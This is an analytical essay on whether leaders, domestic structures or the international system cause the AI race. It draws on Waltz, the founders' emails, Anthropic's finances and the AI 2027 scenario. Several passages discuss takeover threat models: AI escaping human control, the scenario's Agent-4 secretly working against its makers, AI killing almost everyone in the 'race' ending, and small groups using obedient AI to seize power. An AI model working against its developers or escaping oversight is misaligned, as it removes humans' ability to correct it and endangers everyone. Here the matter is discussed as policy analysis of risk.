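# What causes the AI race: leaders, domestic structures or the international system

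## The question, the three levels and how to test a claim about cause

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states build more capable artificial intelligence faster, or take more risk in building it, because each expects its rivals to do the same. Writers call this pattern race dynamics. In late 2026, the race is among American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also between the United States and China. Several leaders of these companies say publicly that the pace is faster than is safe, yet they continue. The usual explanations for this place the cause at one of three levels. Some writers attribute the race to what particular leaders believe and want (the individual level). Others attribute it to the companies, investors, interest groups and forms of government inside a country (the state level), or to the relations among states that have no authority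 above them (the system level).

Each answer calls for a different remedy. A board can dismiss a chief executive and a legislature can pass a law, but nobody can appoint a government over the United States and China.

### The contestants and what they rush

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. These include Moonshot, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose sudden fame in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

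Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the measure used. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, in which the performance gap averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, though China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in reporting a small gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. These figures need not conflict. The percentages measure differences in test scores, which shrink as strong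 models approach a test's maximum score, while the lag in months measures how long the follower takes to match the leader's earlier performance. That lag can stay long even as scores converge.

Both measures may be the wrong ones for deciding whether to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If the derived part is large, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too.

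Critics worry most about the handover of AI research to AI systems. METR, an organisation that measures what such systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate covers only one company, but even its lower end is an acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also hold that no company is on track to align such a system, which means making sure it pursues the goals its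 makers intend. Governments also have little time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecaster Thomas Larsen argues for spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year it would take on the present course. Larsen and his co-authors want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown.

One of the three feared catastrophes is that AI systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Another is a war between the great powers, which could start, for instance, if the one that is losing attacks before the other's lead becomes unbeatable. The third is that a few people, in a company or a government, use AI that obeys them to seize power over everyone else.

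Experts disagree about which of these to fear, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to whether they assume the builders of a superintelligence could keep control of it. People who think they could expect the first builder to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. People who think control would fail expect extinction or permanent disempowerment. A third camp doubts that AI will overturn the existing order at all. The assumption about control matters for the question of cause because the prospect of a decisive advantage gives leaders a reason to race only if they expect to stay in control.

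### Waltz's three images

The scheme of three levels comes from the study of war. In 1951 Kenneth Waltz, then a graduate student at Columbia University, realised that writers on international relations contradicted one another because they were looking for the cause of war in different places. His book *Man, the State and War* (Waltz, 1959) sorts explanations into three "images", which place the cause of war in human nature and behaviour, in the internal structure of states, or in the system of states. He first called these levels of analysis, but he explains in a 2001 preface that he dropped the phrase because people who think in levels easily come to suppose that they may pick whichever one they like. That temptation is just as strong for anyone who sorts the causes of an AI race.

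Waltz's first image needs to be adjusted for debates about AI. It concerns human nature at large, which hardly changes from one decade to the next. In these debates, the individual level concerns particular people, such as the head of a company or a president, who can be replaced within that time.

Waltz found the first two images inadequate. *Anarchy and War* (Pechlivanis, 2012), a student essay that gathers the main objections to Waltz's book, recounts his reasoning. If human nature caused the war of 1914, it equally caused the peace of 1910, so it explains neither. The internal character of states also falls short, because liberal states grow less liberal as they contend with illiberal ones, and the Marxist parties of Europe sided with their own nations in the First World War despite their pacifist talk. That left the third image, whose central fact is anarchy. Anarchy here means a situation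 in which no overarching authority has enforcement power over politically autonomous actors (Clarkson, 2025, *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*), rather than disorder. Waltz concluded that wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent them".

Waltz called anarchy the permissive cause of war, a condition that lets wars happen without triggering any particular one. Particular wars are set off by immediate causes, which he also called efficient causes and located in people and states.

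The comparison of 1910 with 1914 relies on a test that applies generally. If a factor was the same in two cases but the outcomes differed, that factor cannot explain the difference. Pechlivanis, following the political scientist Greg Cashman, applies this test to Waltz's own explanation, anarchy. Europe had no government above its states in either year, so anarchy cannot explain the difference between them any more than human nature can.

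Rolf (2025) argues in *What's wrong with these pictures?* that Waltz's treatment of agency, meaning what people and states choose to do, contains a fatal contradiction. In 1959 Waltz argued that agency is constant and so cannot explain why there is sometimes war and sometimes peace. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he argued that agency varies and so cannot explain why war constantly recurs. The contradiction is real, but each rule of inference is sound by itself, and together they show that whether a cause can explain an outcome depends heavily on how the outcome is described. A constant may help to explain why great powers have gone on fighting for centuries, but it cannot explain why they fought in one year and not in another.

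A constant can explain why rivals race over AI at all, but only something that changed can explain why the race quickened in 2026. That test is hard to pass at every level, because anarchy, ambition and the wish for profit are all centuries older than the AI industry. The remaining candidates at the individual level are who leads and what that person believes about AI. At the state level, they are the supply of money, the state of the law and whom the president listens to.

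The system level has its own variables, which critics of Waltz tend to overlook. Clarkson traces Waltz's thinking to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined peaceable, solitary people driven together by floods and earthquakes. Although their motives were benign, they come into conflict because they now live close enough to affect one another. Waltz similarly argues in his 2001 preface that states care more about gains relative to a rival when competition is closer. A drop in China's shortfall from between 10% and 15% to 6% makes the competition closer, and can therefore help explain the AI race at the system level without relying on anarchy alone.

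Other critics doubt that anarchy is a cause. Hidemi Suganami, whose argument Pechlivanis adopts, reasons that the lack of something is the permissive cause of war only if its presence would make war impossible, and that nothing would do so. Civil wars, for example, break out under governments. Randall Schweller observes that states which want only to survive would make a world of "all cops and no robbers", so conflict requires some state to be predatory, or at least to look as if it might be. Alexander Wendt notes that states also cooperate under anarchy and concludes that it "is what states make of it". Even Clarkson, a sympathetic reader, counts anarchy as only one of four conditions for the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The other three are offensive capabilities, the desire to survive and uncertainty about what others intend.

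Suganami's standard is too strict here. Seat belts do not prevent every road death, but the lack of one can still explain a death. Similarly, the system-level case holds if an authority over both Washington and Beijing would make a race much less likely. Pechlivanis likens Waltz to someone who says that a sick man died from lack of medicine and not from his illness. But when the illness is common and the medicine works, people reasonably blame the lack of medicine. Schweller's objection is harder to answer, because it means that a system-level explanation always depends partly on the other levels, even if only on a suspicion about the rival's character.

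### How causes combine, and how to test for them

Suppose that a push towards racing can come from the individual level (I), from the state level (D, for domestic) and from the system level (S), and let R stand for the race. Two simple arrangements are possible:

R = I and D and S

R = I or D or S

Under the "and" arrangement, the causes are jointly necessary, so removing any one of them stops the race. Under the "or" arrangement, the race is overdetermined because each cause suffices alone, so removing one achieves nothing while another remains. People who argue about the AI race often talk past each other on this point. If the causes are jointly necessary, the advocate of each level can truthfully say that there would be no race without the cause they favour. It then makes no sense to ask which cause contributed most, just as nobody can say which of two keys did more to open a safe that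 needs both. If the race is overdetermined, each advocate can truthfully say that the others' remedies would fail.

Waltz's own view of war combines the three levels, roughly as R = S and (I or D). Anarchy has to be present, and then either a leader or domestic pressure starts the war.

The substitution test helps to tell these arrangements apart. One imagines a different leader, company or regime in the same position and considers whether the outcome would change. If it would, the original occupant mattered, but an unchanged outcome does not prove that the occupant had no influence. In Waltz's mixture, a race continues after an ambitious leader is replaced as long as the domestic pressure remains. An observer might conclude that leaders have no influence, even though the same leader would have been enough to start the race in a country without that pressure.

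The test also needs a realistic replacement. Imagining a cautious philosopher at the head of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) proves little if investors would never have funded the lab under such a person. In that case, the investors are the better explanation. The test also has to state how broadly it defines the outcome, because a new leader may delay a product by six months without changing the race. To test the system level, one keeps the leader and changes the competitive position, for example by asking whether the same president would still refuse to slow down if the rival were two years behind instead of two months.

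Companies are hard to place in this scheme. They compete much as states do, since each watches the others, distrusts their promises and fears falling behind. But American companies can race one another only because their government chooses to leave them alone. Anarchy in Waltz's sense cannot be the cause, because that government has courts, police and the power to close them. A sensible way to sort such cases is to ask why the government makes that choice. Lobbying or a free-market doctrine would put the cause at the state level, and a president's personal conviction would put it at the individual level. Fear of China would put it at the system level, even though the companies are all American. Officials can also cite China as a pretext, and then the sorting depends on evidence about their actual motives. OpenAI and DeepSeek, by contrast, compete across a border with no common government.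 The distinction matters in practice for a plan that tilmanr and Schaeffer discuss, under which American companies would deliberately limit how fast capabilities grow, even if no deal with China were possible.

### A worked example: *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario is good practice for this kind of sorting because its writers had to give a reason for every event, though it is evidence only of what informed people find plausible. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose domestic competitors trail it by three to nine months, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps to build the next.

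In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against American competitors. That motive belongs to both the system level and the state level. In mid-2026 China's General Secretary begins to nationalise his country's AI research. He has long preferred manufacturing and distrusts software companies, and he acts only when hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. His temperament delayed a decision that the rivalry caused, and a different General Secretary would perhaps have moved sooner.

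In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government early in 2027. The President considers nationalising the company but holds off on the advice of technology executives, who say it would destroy what makes the company valuable. The cause here is at the state level, since the industry has access to the man who regulates it. China then steals Agent-2 and the United States answers with cyberattacks, which is clearly a system-level exchange. By this time, according to the scenario, the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop" OpenBrain, since Congress and the courts are too slow. In July the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because it has the President's support, which is also a state-level cause.

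August is harder to classify. China, which is behind, sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without result. The American side would rather enlarge its lead than make a deal, so this is not a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain but neither can trust the other to keep it. The American preference depends partly on being ahead, which is a system-level fact, and partly on a belief that the American side will control what it builds, which is a fact about the people in charge.

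In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers and asks for a halt. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. The reversed substitution test gives a fairly clear result here. The same leaders could have stopped with little to lose if their rival had been two years behind, so the rival's closeness made stopping hard. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, an act of individual conscience. Domestic structures then shape what follows, through public anger, congressional subpoenas and a government committee that oversees OpenBrain jointly with the company's managers.

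The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the "race" ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to reassess, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The rival, the companies and the public are the same up to the vote, so the whole difference comes from two members who change sides. This makes the vote the clearest individual-level event in the story, and it works as a substitution test. The test is weakened by the fact that the slowdown vote owes something to "immense public pressure", which existed in the other ending too. The writers also finished the race ending first and then looked for a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, so the fork shows what they thought they had to change to get a better result.

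In the race ending, China later offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them. Since China and most of the American public are willing to negotiate, the obstacles to a pause are OpenBrain's influence and the President's judgement.

In the slowdown ending, government action ends the race among American companies but not the race with China. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five leading domestic competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The merger also gives a small group of executives and officials enormous power, and a few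 of them fantasise about taking over the world. The temptation is individual, though a state-level measure created the opportunity. Some hold back because of their character, others because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. In December diplomats discuss a deal with China but do not reach one. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts technical monitoring to ensure that the other complies. This time the commitment problem does fit, along with a domestic worry about appearances.

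The dates have shifted since publication. The forecasters explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues report, the forecasters had returned to 2027 for the superhuman researcher and estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

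AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) concedes that no single American company dominates as OpenBrain did in the original scenario, and gives the leading company two domestic competitors that are only one month behind. If the leader paused in September 2027, an American rival would overtake it before DeepCent caught up. DeepCent's closeness settled the decision about whether to pause in the original, but that decision would now depend largely on domestic competitors, which Washington has the power to stop.

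## The case for blaming the beliefs and ambitions of lab leaders

A small circle of people founded Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of them, Elon Musk, later founded xAI. Several of these founders thought AI might kill everyone, and all of them could have done other work. The case for blaming individuals is that they went ahead because of what they believed about the technology, themselves and one another. On this view, founders with different beliefs would have started fewer labs, and the race would have been slower.

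The evidence is unusually good, because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and the lawsuit made the founders' emails public. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whose account of the founders' motives was true. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish on its website while it was defending itself in the lawsuit. But the founders wrote the emails while they were making the decisions, when they were trying to persuade one another rather than a jury.

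### Four founding decisions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) recall with some regret that their own organisation introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference. That organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit that has worked on superintelligent machines since 2001. The conviction of DeepMind's founders that they could and should build such a machine explains the company's existence better than rivalry does, because it had no comparable laboratory to fear.

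OpenAI's founders had Google in mind as a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that it should be used for the good of the world. Where it was unclear how to do that, five people, including Musk and himself, would decide.

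Musk's reasons were more personal. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony about a 2015 meeting with Larry Page of Google. Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that remark. As a litigant he had reasons to tell the story this way, and OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". But Musk did fear Google at the time. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier, he had written in an email, later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Someone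 who follows that rule will race even when a rival is making no progress.

In 2017 the founders realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps "another reason to change course". The founders then fell out over control. In September two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) For the same reason, they told him, they would not build a company "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk left in February 2018. That December he wrote in an email that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis. OpenAI's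 version of the email contains a redaction, but Tech Emails, an archive of such correspondence, lists it without one.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that safety research requires working with the most capable models, so somebody who puts safety first must build them. Amodei added a geopolitical reason in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In passages excerpted by the newsletter Transformer, he calls it very important that democracies "have the upper hand" when powerful AI arrives, and suggests an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies, to secure this. Anthropic also teaches the safety argument to its models. Business Today (2026) reports that the constitution for its model Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave, says powerful AI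 is coming regardless, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier.

According to OpenAI's chronology, Musk started xAI in March 2023. Fortune (2023) recounts that he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google. He later complained about what OpenAI had become, so he built xAI as a counterweight to it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) concluded that the trial had exposed the "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires who steer AI. The emails support this, though they also contain much self-reproach. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks that it "takes a back seat to his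 commercial ambitions", since Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

A founder who cared only about keeping AI out of worse hands, and not about being in charge, would at least consider joining the most careful existing lab and strengthening it. Musk proposed a merger in January 2018, but he wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his own company. Amodei's decision to start a new lab is easier to defend, because he had already worked at OpenAI and left. On the whole, the record fits people who sincerely feared one another and also wanted to be the one in charge, and the fear gave each of them a respectable reason for wanting that.

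### The argument that someone worse would do it

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a whole camp within AI safety whose members hold that superintelligence is inevitable, so that their own group had better build it. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. A lab at the frontier can make the outcome better.
3. The people who would otherwise lead are more dangerous than we are.
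4. Our entry does more good than the added haste does harm.

Altman gave no argument for inevitability in 2015, but one exists. In July 2017 Sutskever reminded his colleagues that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had turned out to be right and had only needed faster hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, a Google research group, had around 100,000 of the necessary chips, while OpenAI had 600. Google would probably have built powerful AI without OpenAI. But a race needs competitors, and in early 2018 Musk thought that everyone except Google was heading for irrelevance. If that had come true, Google's leaders could have slowed down without losing much. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the stronger claim that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". That is true now, largely because several founders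 had already acted on the weaker claim that someone would eventually build it.

The idea that a lab at the frontier can improve the outcome is better supported. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods do not work on small models. Amodei (2026) describes another mechanism, the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account, which supports his strategy. Neither argument justifies everything Anthropic has done, because Amodei concedes that the mechanism works to some extent for a company that is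 not in the lead, and research on large models requires a lab to be near the frontier but not ahead of everyone.

The belief that the others are worse is the weakest of the four. Musk held it about Page and Hassabis, and within two years Sutskever and Brockman held it about Musk. The email in which they said so also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. If the heads of four labs each believe that they would handle AI most safely, at least three of them are wrong, and none has a good way of finding out which. The claim about China is different because it concerns a form of government and does not depend on one founder's opinion of another.

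Even a founder who is right about being more careful may do harm by entering. Let *w* be the chance that the new lab wins, *g* the amount by which it is safer than its rival, and *h* the risk that the extra haste adds whoever wins. Let *m* be the amount by which the newcomer's example makes the rival safer. Entry then lowers the total risk only if

*w* × *g* + (1 − *w*) × *m* > *h*

Suppose the rival, left alone, would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the newcomer would have a 10% chance, so *g* is ten percentage points. If the newcomer's haste adds five points of risk (*h*) and its example has no effect, it needs a better than 50% chance of winning to reduce the overall risk. With four equally matched labs, each has a 25% chance, so *g* would have to be more than four times *h*. The figures are invented, but they show why Amodei relies so heavily on the Race to the Top, which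 is the only term that helps if Anthropic loses. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is *h*, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Why optimists end up in charge

People who think building superintelligence is too dangerous do not found companies to build it. This selection can bias a field's leadership even when nobody in the field reasons badly. If the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a hundred people capable of founding a lab make estimates spread evenly from 0 to 40%, their average estimate is correct. But if only those who put the risk below 10% found labs, the field gets about 25 founders whose average estimate is 5%.

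Yudkowsky and Soares write that, before any of the current companies existed, MIRI's warnings were "the ones you needed to dismiss" if you wanted to build really intelligent machines. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence in 2000, realised the next year that it might not turn out friendly, and so stopped trying to build one. Altman has credited him with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI, which Yudkowsky opposed. His warnings evidently persuaded some readers that the technology would be powerful without persuading them not to build it.

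Amodei counters that builders may be less pessimistic because they know more. He wrote in January that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theoretical stories turn out to be wrong. Experience with a technology does correct some fears about it. But if labs attract people who are already less pessimistic, those people would feel just as well informed, so their confidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic partly conceded this in 2023, when it said it expected very rapid progress but added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

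Old forecasts are a better guide. In his July 2017 update, Sutskever expected to completely solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) by the end of August. He thought that robotics should be completely solved within three years. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, also within three years. None of this happened on time, and in 2026 safety is still unsolved. Sutskever also forecast convincing chatbots and AI that proves theorems, and both arrived later than he expected. Two men's emails are a small sample, but their optimism about capabilities held up much better than their optimism about safety.

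The selected group is also less optimistic about AI than the simple model implies. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Brockman foresaw a solution to safety, but in the same email he wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that many of the newer founders talked about the wrong people having superintelligence and never about the possibility that nobody would control it. That criticism is too harsh on OpenAI's founders. The selection seems to favour people who take the danger seriously but still trust themselves to handle it.

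A second mechanism, the unilateralist's curse, can operate even when no individual is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people who all want the common good can each carry out a plan alone, and each judges the plan with some error. Only the most optimistic of them has to favour the plan for it to go ahead, so it goes ahead too often.

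Suppose that ten actors could each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to proceed. The chance that a given actor holds back is 0.9. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Better leaders would help less than one might hope, because halving each of the ten actors' chance of error from 10% to 5% still leaves a 40% chance that at least one proceeds. Requiring a majority vote would help far more. Even at the 10% error rate, the chance that six or more would make the same mistake is about 0.015%. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" therefore argues that each actor should give weight to what the others would decide.

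Lab leaders do not judge independently. They read the same books and hire one another's staff, so they tend to err together, and if their errors coincided perfectly, the figure would fall back to 10%. But the simple calculation also leaves out that one founder's decision to proceed gives the next a reason to follow. The curse is only partly an individual-level explanation, because it depends on how many people can act alone as well as how likely each is to err, and that number depends on money, chips and law.

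### Two threat models: overconfidence and seizure of power

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a catastrophe that begins when the builders of a superintelligence wrongly assume that they will control it. The builders use methods that grow a system nobody understands, and it develops strange preferences, which it pursues until humans are extinct. A leader's overconfidence starts this sequence, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's account the leader's character matters very little afterwards. They hold that if any group, however careful its leaders, builds such a machine with anything like current techniques, everyone dies. On this view, replacing a reckless chief executive with a prudent one would help only if the new one declined to build it.

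The quality of a builder matters only if safety is hard but achievable. According to Anthropic's 2023 statement, if safety turns out to be easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and if it is impossible, the only useful thing a lab can do is prove it and raise the alarm. In the cases between, a leader may decide the outcome by testing for longer or holding back a suspicious model. Amodei's conviction that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" applies to this middle range. He may be right, but his view also implies that careless choices by leaders could be fatal, which unexpectedly supports the individual-level explanation.

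The other threat model assumes that people can control AI. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and dictatorship, sorts the fears by who ends up ruling, which may be the head of a lab, a government or the AI itself. A lab head who became dictator would be the purest individual-level case. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but AI could remove that need. Amodei worries about weapons with too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks AI companies fourth among the likely culprits, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He reasons that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to brainwash an enormous number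 of customers.

Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control the final AGI. In 2017 they did not accuse him of wanting to be a dictator, but they feared that he would change his mind once he could have that control. This makes the danger less personal than it looks, because almost anyone might do the same, and the remedy they chose was to deny such control to everybody.

The two threats also make each other worse. Fear that Hassabis would seize power helped to create OpenAI, and with a second lab in the race, both had less time to find out whether they could control what they were building.

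### If so few people decide, why don't they stop?

The individual-level case leads to the appealing conclusion that a few people could pause the race. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all called AI dangerous. They are rich and persuasive, and they can easily reach one another. Hassabis was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. The argument is that if these four decided on a pause, other companies and governments would listen, and even the leader of China is only one more person to convince. The four already agree in words to some extent, since Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026.

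The negotiations of 2017 are a discouraging precedent. Having only a few leaders makes it easier to hold a meeting, but it does not make their promises more credible. Four people who had founded a laboratory together so that no one company or person would control AI could not agree on who would hold the votes. Musk proposed a board that would grow to perhaps sixteen members and leave him with 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He promised that his initial control would "change quickly". Sutskever and Brockman did not believe he would keep that promise once there was real progress towards AGI. He also assured them that their freedom to leave would protect them, but they thought that by then the company would matter more than any individual. They faced this commitment problem even though they were friends in a country with courts and enforceable contracts.

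The usual reply to the four-person pact is that a leader who slows down will be overtaken or replaced. Anthropic lost some of its lead this way. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but put safety research ahead of a public release, and it released Claude once other public systems had narrowed the gap. A pact would remove the danger of being overtaken by other members, but companies outside it could still catch up, and each month of restraint would give them more reason to try.

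A pact among chief executives to slow down would not protect them from being replaced. Musk controls his companies and could slow them down without asking anyone. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were given their power by people who expect progress and could withdraw it. Formal authority over a lab can also matter less than the support of its staff and investors, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when they dismissed Altman and took him back within days. The case for blaming individuals is therefore strongest for the years when a few people were deciding whether to start these companies. It weakens once the companies exist, because the founders then have backers who can look for somebody willing to move faster.

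## The case for blaming companies, investors and market competition

If corporate structure drives the race, a company whose founders worry deeply about AI should still behave much like its rivals. Anthropic comes close to fitting that description. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic will limit the pace of its development only if the whole industry does. He reports that its business plan centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Companies tend to exaggerate business risks in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over risks left out, but that motive does not explain Anthropic's plan to hand AI research over to AI as fast as its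 rivals do.

On this view, Anthropic's leaders act as they do because of the company's obligations, customers and competitors, and any successor would face the same ones.

### From computing power to release deadlines

Frontier models need more computing power than any founder can pay for. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has taken on $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who counts more than leases, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. By some estimates, the industry will spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2026.

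Sales do not cover commitments of that size. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Primack (2026) explains in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the big AI companies need investors because their revenue is massive but their spending has grown faster. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $93.5 billion. This was the largest share offering on record, ahead of the $85.7 billion that Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX raised in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

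Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) calls it "nowhere near profitable" and cites a loss of $42 billion in 2025. Mowshowitz calls it profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. He attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting rule that, as Anthropic's share price rose, made it revalue notes it had issued. By his count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. If so, Anthropic needed the listing to fund its commitments rather than its current bills. The cash and the proceeds of the listing come to about $225 billion, which leaves more than $190 billion of the leases, or about $575 billion of Mowshowitz's wider total, for future customers and investors to pay.

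Outside capital then creates an implicit revenue target. The day after the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. If they later pay only ten times sales, which would still be high for most companies, its sales will have to quadruple for it to keep its current value. One investment manager told Reuters that the price "assumes years of rapid growth".

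The revenue target in turn presses a lab to release models sooner. A lab earns its revenue by selling access to its models, and many customers can switch to a rival's better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A safety team that asks for three more months of testing is therefore asking the company to give up three months of sales of its best product while its lease payments continue. This link between financial pressure and release dates is the least well documented part of the argument, because it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on records of a lab that cut its testing short to meet a payment.

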